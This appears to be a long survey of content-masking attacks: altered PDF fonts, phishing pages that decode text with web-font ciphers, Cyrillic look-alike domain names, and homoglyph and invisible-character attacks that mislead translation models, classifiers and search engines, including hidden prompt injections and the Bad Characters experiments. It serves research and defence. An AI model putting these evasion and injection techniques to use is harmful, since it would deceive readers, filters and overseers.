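The software can raise a false alarm when OCR misreads a character in an unaltered font. For example, OCR may read the Icelandic letter "þ" (U+00FE) as a "p" (U+0070). The researchers therefore ran OCR on fonts beforehand and listed the characters it confused, such as "ã" with "a". The software treats each listed character as the plain letter it resembles.

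Markwood and colleagues compared this check with OCR of the whole document in three experiments. The first used ten PDFs with 5% to 20% of the characters altered. For the second, they made ten PDFs of one to ten pages, with 30% of the characters altered, to see whether length affected detection. The third measured the time taken on 20 PDFs of one to 20 pages. They concluded that their method was more accurate than OCR of whole pages and less demanding.

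The saving should grow with the length of the document. Each extra page adds a few thousand characters for whole-page OCR to read but may add none to the list, since most of the alphabet appears on the first page. The method should also do well when a forger changes very little, because it checks a single altered letter as closely as any other, while a check of the full pages could lose that letter among the false alarms.

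The researchers made all the test files themselves, though, and a check on fonts can find only tricks that involve fonts. *PDFuzz*, the attack in *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025), doesn't change the letters' shapes. It stores the letters in a jumbled order and gives each one coordinates that put it in the right place on the page. People see normal text, but a program that extracts the letters in their stored order gets nonsense, and software for detecting AI-written text fails. Every letter would pass the 2017 check. So would the transparent, tiny or covered text in Wermelinger's talk, because it uses ordinary characters that people can't see.

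*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector for hidden prompt injections that covers this wider range of tricks. The detector found the hidden text in all 26 documents of a first test, which included 16 PDFs and ten web pages. One hiding method in the test used a font that drew every character as a blank. The files were simple and made for the test, so the perfect score is mainly evidence that the detector can handle many kinds of hiding.

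The character check also suits PDFs better than web pages. On a web page, a font's substitution rules can change a letter that looks right by itself. The program that makes a PDF normally applies these rules before saving the file, and the viewer then draws each stored code without further substitution.

### Signatures, email and barcodes

The University of South Florida patented the check, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe in much the same steps in *Content masking attacks against information-based services and defenses thereto*. The National Science Foundation (2020) gave the university $500,000 to work on tools that verify the content of documents, with a budget running from October 2020 to September 2023.

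Two journal articles then extended the research. In *The Implications of Insecure Use of Fonts Against PDF Documents*, Xiong et al. (2025) collected real PDFs and studied how an attacker could use fonts to bypass digital signatures. A signature lets a reader check that nobody has changed the signed part of a file. But some PDFs name a font without embedding it, so the viewer uses one from the reader's computer. If that font has been altered, the page could display something different while the signature stays valid, because the file hasn't changed. Embedding the font would prevent this, but a dishonest author could still embed an altered one before anybody signs.

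The article also covers email that people read in a browser, where altered fonts could help with spoofing. Xiong et al. recommend guidelines for the safe use of fonts. Such guidelines would help careful authors avoid the signature problem, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest one, so recipients would still need to check the file.

The other article, *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (Xiong et al., 2025), returns to the three attacks of 2017 and adds QR codes and product barcodes. Some fonts draw characters as bars, so that a stored number prints as a barcode. If someone altered such a font, the barcode could encode a different number from the one in the file. This is harder to notice than a wrong word because hardly anyone can read a barcode by eye. A scanner would read the bars correctly but return a number that the document's author never typed.

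The group has also used altered fonts against language models, including the AI peer reviewers that Li and colleagues tested.

### Whether the services changed

Google resisted the attack in 2017, but the later article on content subversion lists Google, Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo as search engines whose indexes accepted disguised text. Either the attack had improved or Google had changed how it handled such files.

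The same article again names Turnitin as vulnerable, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the abstract repeats the 2017 claim almost word for word and may refer to the same experiment. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) reports that Turnitin seems able to find copied passages even when look-alikes from other alphabets replace some letters. Altered fonts are a different problem, because a checker can undo look-alikes with a published list, but no list can cover fonts that each forger can make anew.

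Services that read PDFs were still making the same mistake in 2026. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) altered the fonts in PDFs and gave the files to six platforms, including widely used document-reading AI models. Most of the systems that relied on extracted text got the wrong words, while those that used OCR did not. Luo and colleagues recommend rendering the page as an image and reading the text from that wherever security matters. They also found that arXiv, the online archive of research papers, relied on a file's metadata and font clues to detect PDFs made with the typesetting system TeX, and that they could evade this check without changing how the page looked.

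Conferences still use text to match papers to reviewers, but many have replaced the old word counts. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI* (2024) explains that several leading conferences now use models such as SPECTER, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its content. A better model doesn't help if it receives the wrong words from a PDF. But SPECTER's designers built it to work from a paper's title and abstract, which authors often type into a form when they submit, and an altered font in the PDF can't change that typed text.

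## Phishing pages that decoded their text with a web font

The researchers in the 2017 study made all the altered PDFs themselves, so their results couldn't show whether criminals would use fonts this way. In May 2018 the email security company Proofpoint first saw criminals do so, on a fake login page for a large American bank. The page's text made sense only in the font that came with it. Proofpoint made the case public in January 2019 in *Phishing template uses fake fonts to decode content and evade detection*.

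### The bank kit

The page came from a phishing kit, a ready-made set of files for imitating a company's website and collecting what visitors type. The researchers don't name the bank. They examined many copies of the kit that the criminals had left behind. Most of the dated files were from early June 2018, but the researchers thought the kit could have existed before they first saw it.

Visitors saw an ordinary login page with the bank's stolen branding, but the page's text was scrambled in the HTML and when copied from the screen.

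Earlier phishing kits also scrambled their text, but they usually included a script to unscramble it. A filter can look for such a script, or run it and read the resulting text. The bank kit used the font to decode the text instead, so a filter could run every script on the page and still get gibberish.

Proofpoint found the font in the page's style sheet. An @font-face rule referred to a fonts folder that was missing from the kit, but the style sheet also contained two complete fonts, encoded as text with a method called base64. They were in WOFF and WOFF2, two compressed formats for web fonts.

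According to the company, a WOFF font should have its letters in alphabetical order, and the criminals put different letters in those places. This explanation is slightly imprecise, because WOFF is only a format for packaging fonts, but the result was an ordinary case of font remapping.

The kit also drew the bank's logo from SVG instructions, so the page's source contained no link to the original. If a fake page links to the real logo on the bank's server, the bank may notice.

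The scrambling would probably have protected blind customers, whose screen readers would have read out nonsense instead of a convincing request for a password.

### One phrase in cipher

Suppose a font has its letters in the order of an English keyboard instead of the alphabet.

| Stored letters | a b c d e f g h i j k l m n o p q r s t u v w x y z |
|---|---|
| Letters on screen | q w e r t y u i o p a s d f g h j k l z x c v b n m |

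To display "enter the password to see the recipe", the page has to store this:

cyecd epc jkllbidm ei lcc epc dcvhjc

A filter that searches the page for "password" finds nothing. But each letter always has the same substitute, so the substitute appears as often as the original letter would. Of the 30 letters in the stored phrase, eight are "c" and four are "e", the next most common.

The most common letter in English is "e", so the stored "c" probably stands for "e". The group "epc" appears twice and ends in that letter, which suggests "the" and gives "t" and "h". The word "ei" then starts with "t", so it is probably "to", and "lcc" ends in a double "e", so it could be "see". If "cyecd" is "enter", the long word becomes "??ss?or?".

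Both "password" and "passport" fit those gaps. But the first and fifth letters of "passport" are the same, and in "jkllbidm" they are different, so the word must be "password".

This phrase is easier to decode than most because "e" makes up more than a quarter of it, compared with about an eighth of ordinary English. A page with only a few short labels might have too few letters for counting to work, but patterns of repeated letters within words can help. In "password", only the third and fourth letters match, and a fixed cipher preserves that pattern. A filter could search for the pattern without decoding the text, but it would also match other words, such as "possible".

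A program can also measure whether scrambled text is likely to be a cipher of this kind. It calculates the chance that two letters picked at random from the text are the same:

chance of a match = sum of *n*(*n* − 1) for each letter ÷ *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of times a letter appears and *N* is the total number of letters. For the phrase above, the result is 86 ÷ 870, or about 10%, both before and after encoding. If all 26 letters were equally common in a long text, it would be about 4%. Text that has an uneven mix of letters but no English words is worth checking, though it may just be in another language, such as Polish, so the filter needs more than an English dictionary.

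Proofpoint thought that automated systems could easily detect the page because the cipher was so simple. But Chris Dawson, who led its threat intelligence work, told SC Media in *phishing kit leverages web fonts to obfuscate source code* that the method could get past many older security systems still in wide use. Both can be true, because a program designed to look for a cipher can easily break this one, but a filter that only matches known phrases doesn't decode the text.

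Letter counts also become less useful if a font draws several different codes as "e", because no single code then stands out.

### The DHL pages

The next well-documented case was a campaign of fake DHL pages that used a font cipher. The security company FireEye detected them at more than 100 web addresses from December 2020. *Phishing Campaign Leverages WOFF Obfuscation and Telegram Channels for Communication*, written by Sapaden, Dalla and colleagues for Mandiant, then part of FireEye, describes the campaign. The post first appeared on FireEye's site on 26 January 2021 under Sapaden's name and is now on Google Cloud's site.

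Victims got an email that seemed to come from DHL, with a link to a fake tracking page. The page asked for credit card details, showed a generic response and sent the details to the criminals. As in the bank kit, a style sheet loaded the font that made the text readable.

The campaign also matched the page's language to the visitor's location, with versions in English, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages. The criminals received stolen data immediately, through email and channels on the messaging app Telegram. The researchers got into one channel and found card details.

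Sapaden and colleagues also found copies of the same style sheet on four other websites, which the criminals seemed to use for storage. Reusing the file may have been convenient, but it also made the copies easier to detect. The researchers published hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) of the style sheet and the font, which other companies could use to recognise exact copies. The criminals could avoid detection this way by changing the font slightly, since even a small change produces a different hash.

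The server blocked visitors that appeared to be security scanners. It blocked an internet address after five visits or three submitted forms, and it blocked networks whose names contained words such as "google" or "barracuda", the name of a security company. A scanner that got past these blocks still received the scrambled text.

A scanner that does reach the page can ignore the text and judge the page by its appearance. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of a copied brand, such as its logo, colours and login form. Criminals can rewrite a page's HTML in minutes, but they need the page to look like the real one. The detector is unaffected by a font cipher but weak against plain login forms with no branding, which give it little to recognise.

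### Whether signed fonts would have helped

On 14 January 2019, Levantovsky (2019), an engineer at the font company Monotype, wrote to the W3C's web fonts group about the bank kit. He called its cipher a clever idea and asked whether the group had been too optimistic in dismissing digital signatures for fonts, and whether the WOFF2 standard needed a stronger security section.

An OpenType font can contain a signature in a table called DSIG. According to Microsoft's *DSIG* specification, signing and checking work like this:

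1. The signer's software calculates a hash of the whole font.
2. It signs the hash with a private key, which only the signer should have.
3. The recipient's software calculates the hash again and uses the matching public key to check the signature.

If somebody changes the font after step 2, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. A valid signature therefore identifies who signed the font, normally its maker, and shows that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the glyph for "a" looks like an "a", so a criminal can scramble the alphabet and then sign the font. Microsoft says that anyone can get the necessary certificate free or very cheaply.

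Jonathan Kew, an editor of the first WOFF standard, made this objection within the hour, in *How can you tell when a web font technology gone mainstream?* (2019). He also thought the kit changed little, because there were already countless ways to hide a page's words from a scanner that read only the source. For example, a page could store a bank's name backwards and use Unicode's text-direction characters to display it correctly. Kew would have been more worried by a font that could change the web address the browser itself showed, though he would have blamed the browser for that. Holbrook (2019), at Apple, agreed that a signature was a clue to a font's origin, "not intent".

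Browsers could go further and accept only fonts signed by companies they trust. This would block an unknown criminal's font, but also fonts from small designers and signed fonts that a site has trimmed to the characters it needs. A signature also wouldn't guarantee that the text people see matches the text machines read. If Playtype signed ShieldFont, the signature would be genuine, but the font would still hide the decoy words.

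WOFF2 also doesn't allow for such a check. The format reorganises a font's data to compress it. The browser then rebuilds a font that looks the same but may not match the original file exactly, which would make the signature invalid. Lunde (2015), at Adobe, asked whether this was a security problem. W3C's *WOFF File Format 2.0* (2024), edited by Levantovsky, still requires software to remove the signature before compressing the font. Its security appendix says that WOFF2 fonts contain no scripts but doesn't mention misleading glyphs.

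Signatures did little even where they remained. Dowling, who had helped specify them, called the existing code "entirely worthless" in *DSIG spec issue* (2020) because nobody checked every part of a signature.

### How common the method is

There appears to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of an altered font in a live phishing attack, and no count of how often criminals use one. Older evidence also suggests the method was unusual. Proofpoint described its 2018 find as apparently unique, and Sapaden and colleagues still called the method rare in 2021, though they had seen similar attacks on banks. Akamai's *Catch Me If You Can*, a survey of tricks in phishing kits, gives the bank kit as its only font example.

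The nearest recent count comes from *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 386 phishing emails that people reported to a French organisation in 2024. The study compared each email's source with its appearance and recorded ten ways of hiding the contents from filters, which did not include altered fonts.

| Method | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text inside an image | 181 | 47.0% |
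| Base64 encoding | 120 | 31.2% |
| Deliberately broken HTML | 111 | 28.8% |
| Look-alike characters | 1 | 0.3% |

A scrambled source beside readable text would have been hard to miss in this comparison, so the sample probably contained no font ciphers. As a rule of thumb, if something doesn't appear in *n* random samples, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, or about 0.8% here. But reports to one French organisation aren't a random sample of the world's phishing. More importantly, Dalmiere and colleagues didn't study the websites that the emails linked to, and both known font ciphers were on websites.

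Judging by the table, criminals might skip the font because they can hide text from the same filters by putting it in an image, which anyone can make.

Criminals still try to break up the words that filters look for. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe emails to Microsoft's customers with invisible Unicode characters inside words, such as one that splits "funding" into "fun" and "ding". Xakep's *Спамеры используют невидимые символы Unicode для обхода фильтров* (2026) reports that daily detections rose from 21,000 to 1.3 million after 9 February 2026, peaked at 2.37 million, and fell sharply after 15 May.

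This trick doesn't need a font, so the figures don't measure font ciphers, but they do show that hiding words is often not enough to evade a filter. According to Xakep, Microsoft's Defender used other evidence, such as the senders' reputations and internet addresses, to catch more than 99% of the messages. Similarly, a fake bank page with a perfect font cipher would still have a suspicious web address.

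Font ciphers could also be more common than reported. Xiong and colleagues ran their altered fonts through 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them. A detector that recognises a fake bank site by its logo can block the page without anyone learning that its text was scrambled.

Some news reports about fonts and phishing can be mistaken for examples of this technique. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Campaign Hides Lua Loader as TrueType Font File* covered a large campaign in which the supposed font was a malicious script that had a font's file extension and didn't alter any letters.

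## Look-alike domain names and the apple.com demonstration

A careful visitor can still check the web address of a phishing page that uses a font cipher, but look-alike characters can disguise the address too. The browser displays the address in its own, unaltered font, but the name contains letters from another alphabet that have the same shapes as familiar ones.

### The warning in 2002

Domain names could once contain only the letters a to z, digits and a few other characters. Around 2000, internet standards bodies began preparing for names in other alphabets, so that a Russian newspaper could have an address in Russian. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned in *The Homograph Attack* (2002) that this would also help people imitate English names, because the Russian letters "а", "е", "р" and "у" look like English ones.

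Gabrilovich and Gontmakher, two doctoral students at the Technion in Israel, demonstrated a look-alike domain name by registering a copy of microsoft.com with a Russian "с" and two Russian "о"s. They bought the name legally from Register.com, though most browsers at the time needed extra software to open it.

They had in mind a recent fraud in which an anonymous site copied the look of Bloomberg's news service and announced a false takeover of PairGain Technologies. The company's shares rose 31% and then collapsed. The link to the story showed only a numerical address, which should have made readers suspicious. A look-alike of Bloomberg's domain name would have removed that clue.

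They also imagined a fake bank site that passed all its traffic to the real bank. Customers could bank there normally, and even bookmark the address, while the criminal collected their passwords for years.

Gabrilovich and Gontmakher suggested that browsers could colour foreign letters in an address, or use a map of identical-looking letters to search for existing similar names. They thought a ban on mixing alphabets would be simpler but would block some useful names. Browsers later relied heavily on a version of that ban.

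### How the network stores the names

The system that looks up domain names still works with the old characters, so a browser converts any other letters into a code called Punycode, which starts with "xn--". It converts each label (a part of the name between dots) separately.

Zheng (2017), in *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, gives the example of "аpple.com" with a Cyrillic first letter, which becomes xn--pple-43d.com. The code keeps the four ordinary letters, and "43d" records the missing one:

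1. In Punycode, a to z stand for 0 to 25 and the digits 0 to 9 stand for 26 to 35. So "4", "3" and "d" mean 30, 29 and 3.
2. Together they make 30 + (29 × 35) + (3 × 35²) = 4,720. (The multipliers can differ for later letters in a name.)
3. The missing letter could go in any of five places: before, between or after the letters of "pple". Dividing 4,720 by 5 gives 944 with a remainder of 0.
4. A remainder of 0 puts the letter at the front. Adding 944 to 128, the first code after the ordinary characters, gives 1,072. In hexadecimal that is U+0430, the Cyrillic "а".

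The encoded form of this name differs from apple.com, so the network treats them as separate domains. But a person may mistake one for the other when a browser turns the code back into letters.

### A name with no mixture to detect

By 2017, Chrome, Firefox and Opera showed the encoded form of a label that mixed certain scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic. This rule applied to "аpple" with one Cyrillic letter. But every letter in "apple" has a Cyrillic look-alike, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to replace at least one letter. Thirty of them mix the two scripts. The other replaces all five letters, so the label is entirely Cyrillic and the rule does not apply.

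Zheng registered that one.

| Latin letter | Code point | Cyrillic letter | Code point |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | U+0061 | а | U+0430 |
| p | U+0070 | р | U+0440 |
| p | U+0070 | р | U+0440 |
| l | U+006C | ӏ | U+04CF |
| e | U+0065 | е | U+0435 |

The look-alike domain's encoded form is xn--80ak6aa92e.com. The code doesn't resemble "apple" because the name has no Latin letters for the encoding to keep. The name passed the browsers' check because it used a single script, as a legitimate Russian name would, so they displayed what looked like apple.com.

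On Windows and Linux, the fonts made the two names look identical. CIO reported that the "l" looked slightly different on a Mac. Safari wasn't vulnerable, and Internet Explorer showed the Cyrillic letters only if the computer was set up for a language that used them.

Few well-known names can be spelled entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes. Cyrillic has no close match for the "f" in "microsoft", for example, so the 2002 copy had to mix Cyrillic and Latin letters.

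### What Chrome changed

Zheng reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox on 20 January 2017, and Google released a fix in Chrome 58 that April. Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, the record of the Firefox developers' debate, explains how the fix worked. Chrome checked the Cyrillic letters in a label against a list of 22 that could pass for Latin ones. If all of them were on the list and the address ended in Latin letters, such as ".com", Chrome showed the encoded form.

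A name was exempt if it contained even one Cyrillic letter outside the list, such as "ж". Names with a Cyrillic ending were also exempt, so "аррӏе.рф" stayed in Cyrillic.

The change affected about 2,800 of roughly a million international names under .com, or 0.3%. The developers didn't know how many of those belonged to honest owners. A broader check would have affected many more names. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had earlier turned off a general test for whole-script look-alikes because it would have blocked ordinary labels such as "bücher", the German word for books.

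### Why Firefox's developers declined

Firefox's developers first considered banning the letter "ӏ", but a reviewer asked whether legitimate Cyrillic names might need it. The ban also wouldn't have stopped other imitations, such as a Cyrillic "асе.com".

Gervase Markham argued that the fault lay with the registry, the organisation that manages the names under an ending such as .com. A registry can check a new name against its list of existing names before accepting it. A browser has no such list and only milliseconds to check a name, as Mozilla noted when it reviewed its rules. Some registries already made sure that two look-alike names had the same owner, and Markham didn't want to penalise their customers because other registries were careless.

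He also objected to treating Cyrillic as a second-class script. He wrote that if Russians had invented the internet and Latin letters had been added later, English speakers would resent having their names displayed as code.

Mozilla had tried stricter policies before. In February 2005, it temporarily showed every international domain name in its encoded form (Mozilla, 2005). It later displayed foreign letters only under domain endings whose registries had satisfactory rules. *IDN Display Algorithm* explains that Mozilla relaxed this policy in 2012, partly because many new endings were about to make its list of approved endings too hard to maintain. Mozilla knew that the new rules allowed whole-script look-alikes.

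Daniel Veditz, another Mozilla developer, pointed out that Chrome's fix protected people when a registry failed to do its job. It also covered subdomains, which registries don't control because owners add these labels in front of their own domain names. The developer of Chrome's fix would have preferred to leave most of the problem to Safe Browsing, Google's service that warns about dangerous sites. But he conceded that it might react too slowly if a criminal registered a name and used it against one person within hours.

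I think Chrome had the better argument. Markham was right that registries could check names more thoroughly, but the .com registry had accepted this one, and Firefox's users had no influence over that. Showing a name in code hurts an honest Bulgarian business under .com, but its site still opens, whereas a customer who trusts the wrong address can lose a password.

### Comparing skeletons

Chrome's 22-letter list can show that a name might pass for Latin, but not which name it resembles. Unicode Technical Standard 39 has a test for that, which the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) sets out. It reduces each name to a "skeleton" in which one character stands for a whole group of look-alikes:

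1. Normalise the name, which here separates letters from their accents.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, the representative that a published table lists for its group. A character with no entry stays as it is.
4. Normalise the result again.

Two names count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. (Names with right-to-left letters first need rearranging into the order in which they appear on screen.)

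The standard's example compares the English word "scope" with the Cyrillic "ѕсоре". The prototypes of the five Cyrillic letters are s, c, o, p and e, so both words have the skeleton "scope" and match under the test.

Normalising Zheng's name changes nothing, and the name has no invisible characters to remove. The table then maps "а" to "a", each "р" to "p" and "е" to "e". The skeleton of the Latin "apple" is "apple" itself, so the two names match only if the table maps the remaining letter, "ӏ", to "l".

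| Prototype for "ӏ" (U+04CF) | Skeleton of the Cyrillic name | Skeleton of "apple" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | apple | apple | Yes |
| i | appie | apple | No |

I believe the published table has used "i". If so, the basic test misses the best-known example of the problem. Anyone relying on the table should check the entry in their version. The capital form, "Ӏ" (U+04C0), does match "l" in another of the standard's examples, a Cyrillic version of "circle".

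An upright stroke such as "ӏ" resembles both an "l" and an "i" without its dot, but the table can't group it with both. If it did, the test would have to treat "l" and "i" as the same letter, and "flat" would match "fiat". The Consortium accepts some odd groupings of this kind because measuring how similar each pair of shapes is would take far more computing and better data.

### False alarms and gaps

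Whether two characters look alike also depends on the font, so the Consortium judged them mainly in the fonts that major operating systems use for menus and address bars. A pair that is indistinguishable in those fonts may be easy to tell apart in others, as "l" and its look-alike were on a Mac.

A match also doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Latin and Cyrillic share so many shapes that, according to the standard, a search for possible look-alikes is likely to flag large numbers of legitimate names. For example, "circle" in Latin letters fits under .com and its Cyrillic look-alike fits under .рф, and both owners could be honest. The standard suggests warning people when the script doesn't suit the ending, but such a warning can be wrong because some honest sites use one script for the name and another for the ending.

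Gaps in the table cause the opposite mistake. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo counts 6,565 characters in the table and considers its coverage the main weakness. The table can match one character with another, or with a sequence, but not two different sequences that look the same. The standard's example is the Tamil word "shri", which people can type in two ways that look identical on some common systems. The Consortium is still collecting look-alikes, especially in the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia.

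The table also changes between versions, so a registry that stored the skeletons of all its names would have to recalculate them after an update, or it might miss a match.

### What browsers and registries do now

Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* still uses Zheng's domain name to illustrate its test for Cyrillic look-alikes. The test now exempts domain endings that have many Cyrillic names, such as .ru and .ua. Chrome also removes accents from a name and compares its skeleton with those of popular sites, so "googlé.com" matches "google.com" and is displayed in encoded form. The standard's test alone would keep the accent and find no match.

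Chrome can block a page with a full-screen warning if its domain name has the same skeleton as the name of one of 500 leading sites or of a site the person has recently used. It makes exceptions for sites the person already visits often and for look-alikes that redirect safely to the real site.

These checks haven't caught every look-alike domain. In 2020, University of Illinois researchers told Mozilla that Chrome still displayed some of them normally, including imitations of US government and military domains.

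In Mozilla's *IDN spoofing*, Firefox's developers discussed adopting a list of popular sites. Jonathan Kew thought it wrong to protect busy sites better than small ones. Veditz agreed that it was unfair but replied that phishers mostly imitate sites with many users, so a list would protect the most people. He wasn't sure it was worth the effort, because many victims fall for addresses that look nothing like the real one. The proposal was still open in August 2025.

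Firefox still displayed Zheng's name as apple.com in August 2024, according to Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working*. A developer said there that a fix for the Cyrillic name was coming. Firefox also has a setting that shows every international name in its encoded form, which suits people who read only English but not those who use Russian or Chinese addresses every day.

According to Chromium, major registries now refuse most mixtures of Latin with scripts other than Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A Chromium developer told Mozilla that he recalled finding no .com names that a stricter rule on mixing would affect. This was apparently because Verisign, which runs .com, already enforced one of its own. Verisign's rule would stop the 2002 copy of microsoft.com, but not a name written entirely in Cyrillic.

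Registries can prevent whole-script copies by declaring look-alike letters "blocked variants". According to the Unicode standard, once someone registers one version of a name, nobody else can register the other. ICANN (2025), which coordinates the domain name system, lists variants across Latin, Greek and Cyrillic in its rules for Cyrillic endings. But those rules cover only the endings themselves, such as .рф, so each registry still decides which names to accept under its own ending.

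### Who is misled

A person who sees Zheng's domain name in its Cyrillic form reads "apple.com". An agent that reads screenshots would make the same mistake if the screenshot included the address bar. Showing the encoded form, "xn--80ak6aa92e.com", helps both because it looks nothing like Apple's address.

Software that compares the characters' codes finds two different names. According to Chromium, a password manager that saved a login for the real site won't fill it in on the copy. The missing login should make a customer suspicious, although they could still type the password themselves. This protection also works only if the saved address was genuine. In the bank scenario from 2002, a customer who first saved a password on the fake site would have it filled in there on every visit.

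An agent that logs in or pays on someone's behalf could make the same exact comparison with a saved address before it sends anything. It shouldn't leave that decision to a language model's reading of the name. No published test appears to examine how language models handle look-alike domain names, but *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) shows that invisible changes to ordinary text can mislead AI systems that read it.

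## Look-alike characters in search queries and language-model input

A browser can show a suspicious domain name in its encoded form, but it has no such rule for the text of an article, a search query or a message to a chatbot. A homoglyph in that text looks like an ordinary letter, and its effect depends on how the receiving software handles the code point.

### One letter in "bank"

The words "bank" and "bаnk" look the same, but the second contains a Cyrillic "а". Most web pages store text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte (a number from 0 to 255) for an unaccented Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one.

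| Word | Stored bytes |
|---|---|
| bank, with the Latin "a" (U+0061) | 98, 97, 110, 107 |
| bаnk, with the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) | 98, 208, 176, 110, 107 |

To read the Cyrillic letter "а", software subtracts 192 from the byte 208 and 128 from the byte 176, which leaves 16 and 48. It then multiplies 16 by 64 and adds 48 to get 1,072, which is 430 in hexadecimal, so the code point is U+0430.

An exact search for "bank" misses the word when it is spelled with look-alike characters. The same problem can distort linguistic research that counts words in large collections of text. *Data interference* (2025) gives an example in which "love" contains look-alike letters, and a simple count of the word would miss those cases.

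A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut up the text, use a method called byte pair encoding. The tokenizer starts with single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a list of pairs that were common in its training text. Suppose a very small tokenizer has this list:

1. a + n makes "an"
2. an + k makes "ank"
3. b + ank makes "bank"
4. 208 + 176 makes the Cyrillic "а"
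5. n + k makes "nk"

It applies the joins in order.

| Step | Latin "a" | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b, a, n, k | b, 208, 176, n, k |
| After joins 1 to 3 | bank | b, 208, 176, n, k |
| After join 4 | bank | b, а, n, k |
| After join 5 | bank | b, а, nk |

The ordinary word becomes one token, and the altered word becomes three. A real tokenizer has many thousands of joins and may split the altered word differently. But unless other software replaces the Cyrillic letter first, the tokenizer can't produce its usual token for "bank", because that token stands for four Latin letters and the altered word has only three.

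Some older models replace any piece of text outside their vocabulary with a single marker, so they can lose the word completely. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) attributes a text classifier's errors on homoglyphs to rare or unknown tokens. A model that keeps the three pieces may still recognise the word, especially in a sentence about money.

### The *Bad Characters* experiments

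The best-known early tests are in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), which was presented at a security conference in 2022. Google Translate correctly rendered "paypal" as "PayPal" in Russian, but when the researchers typed the word with a Cyrillic "а", it returned "папа", or "father".

Homoglyphs were one of four kinds of change in the study:

- A homoglyph replaces a visible letter with a look-alike.
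- An invisible character adds a code that takes up no space on the screen. (Microsoft (2026) describes a block of Unicode with an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter, such as U+E0061 for "a".)
- A reordering character changes the direction of the text, so that a stored "4321" can appear as "1234".
- A deleting character, such as a backspace, removes a stored letter from the display.

Boucher's 2024 thesis, which includes these experiments, has an example that uses only homoglyphs. It replaces the "j", an "i" and an "h" in "I just can't believe where she was" with look-alikes. The French translation then meant roughly "I believe that I can't underestimate the place where the scribe was e".

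The researchers tested five tasks: translating text, detecting abusive comments, judging how two sentences relate, finding names and recognising emotions. They used five open models and three commercial services, with no more than five changes to each text. For each sentence, a search program tried 32 candidate changes, kept the most damaging ones and varied them for up to ten rounds.

In some tests, the researchers chose an answer in advance and tried to make the model give it. The table shows the highest success rates with five changes.

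| Task | Possible answers | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How two sentences relate | 3 | 80.0% |
| Emotion in a sentence | 6 | 79.2% |
| Type of name in a sentence | 4 | 90.2% |

Each of these rates is the best result from any of the four methods, so they don't show the effect of homoglyphs alone. They also include some easy successes. In the first task, the researchers aimed for each of the three answers in turn, including the correct one, so they expected to succeed about 33% of the time without changing anything. In the name test, they counted a success if the model gave the chosen label to even one piece of the text.

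Boucher and colleagues concluded that one change could seriously reduce a model's performance and that three could make most models useless. This conclusion covers all four methods they tested, not just look-alike characters. Because a search program chose the changes, the results reflect what a determined person could do, and an accidental Cyrillic letter might do less. But Boucher reports that when the team made changes by hand, the first or second random attempt usually worked, particularly on models that choose between a few labels.

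The models in these tests were older and more specialised than today's chatbots, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Pages that only one spelling can find

A search engine's index lists the pages that contain each word, like the index of a book. If the engine treats "bank" and "bаnk" (spelled with a Cyrillic "а") as different words, someone can hide a page from people who type the word normally and show it only to people who search for the altered spelling.

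*Homoglyphs for SEO* (2014) describes how a blogger's new post about look-alike letters soon became, by accident, the first search result for a drug name spelled with some of them. The blogger seemed to be the only person who had used that exact combination. *Homoglyphs for SEO* also points out that nobody would type such a spelling.

But people do copy and paste, and *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) studies how someone could exploit this. In the thesis's version of the scenario, a fraudster creates several websites that praise an unproven drug and spells its name with the same look-alike letter on all of them. The fraudster then posts the altered name on social media. A reader who copies it into a search engine finds only the fraudster's sites. The results correctly match the altered spelling, but the reader doesn't know the name was altered and concludes that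 everyone agrees about the drug.

To test the idea, the researchers copied articles from Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English, to their own website and replaced every letter with a randomly chosen homoglyph. They used 100 articles for Google and Bing, and couldn't get Google to index them all even after a year of trying. They could run Elasticsearch, a free search program, on their own computers, so for that test they used all 224,219 articles.

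They then searched for the articles' titles and checked the first page of results.

| Result | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search misses the altered page | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered search finds the altered page | 97% | 71% | 99% |
| Ordinary search finds the ordinary page | 39% | 98% | 98% |

Hiding the pages worked every time. Finding them again worked less reliably on Bing, where fewer pages were in the index.

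The odd 39% figure for ordinary searches on Google probably comes from the experiment's design. The website held eight versions of each article, including some with invisible characters. Boucher suspects that Google treated several of these as duplicates of the ordinary page and picked one at random. Google therefore seems to have ignored certain invisible characters, although it still treated homoglyphs as different letters.

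Replacing every letter with a random look-alike can also make a title look odd, which might warn a careful reader. In a second test on Elasticsearch, the researchers chose look-alikes by hand to make the changes hard to notice, and the results were just as strong. They don't report results from this version for Google or Bing.

Another test used 100 questions on the open web. The researchers measured how many of a question's usual results disappeared when they altered it:

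disruption = 1 − (results in both lists ÷ results in the ordinary list)

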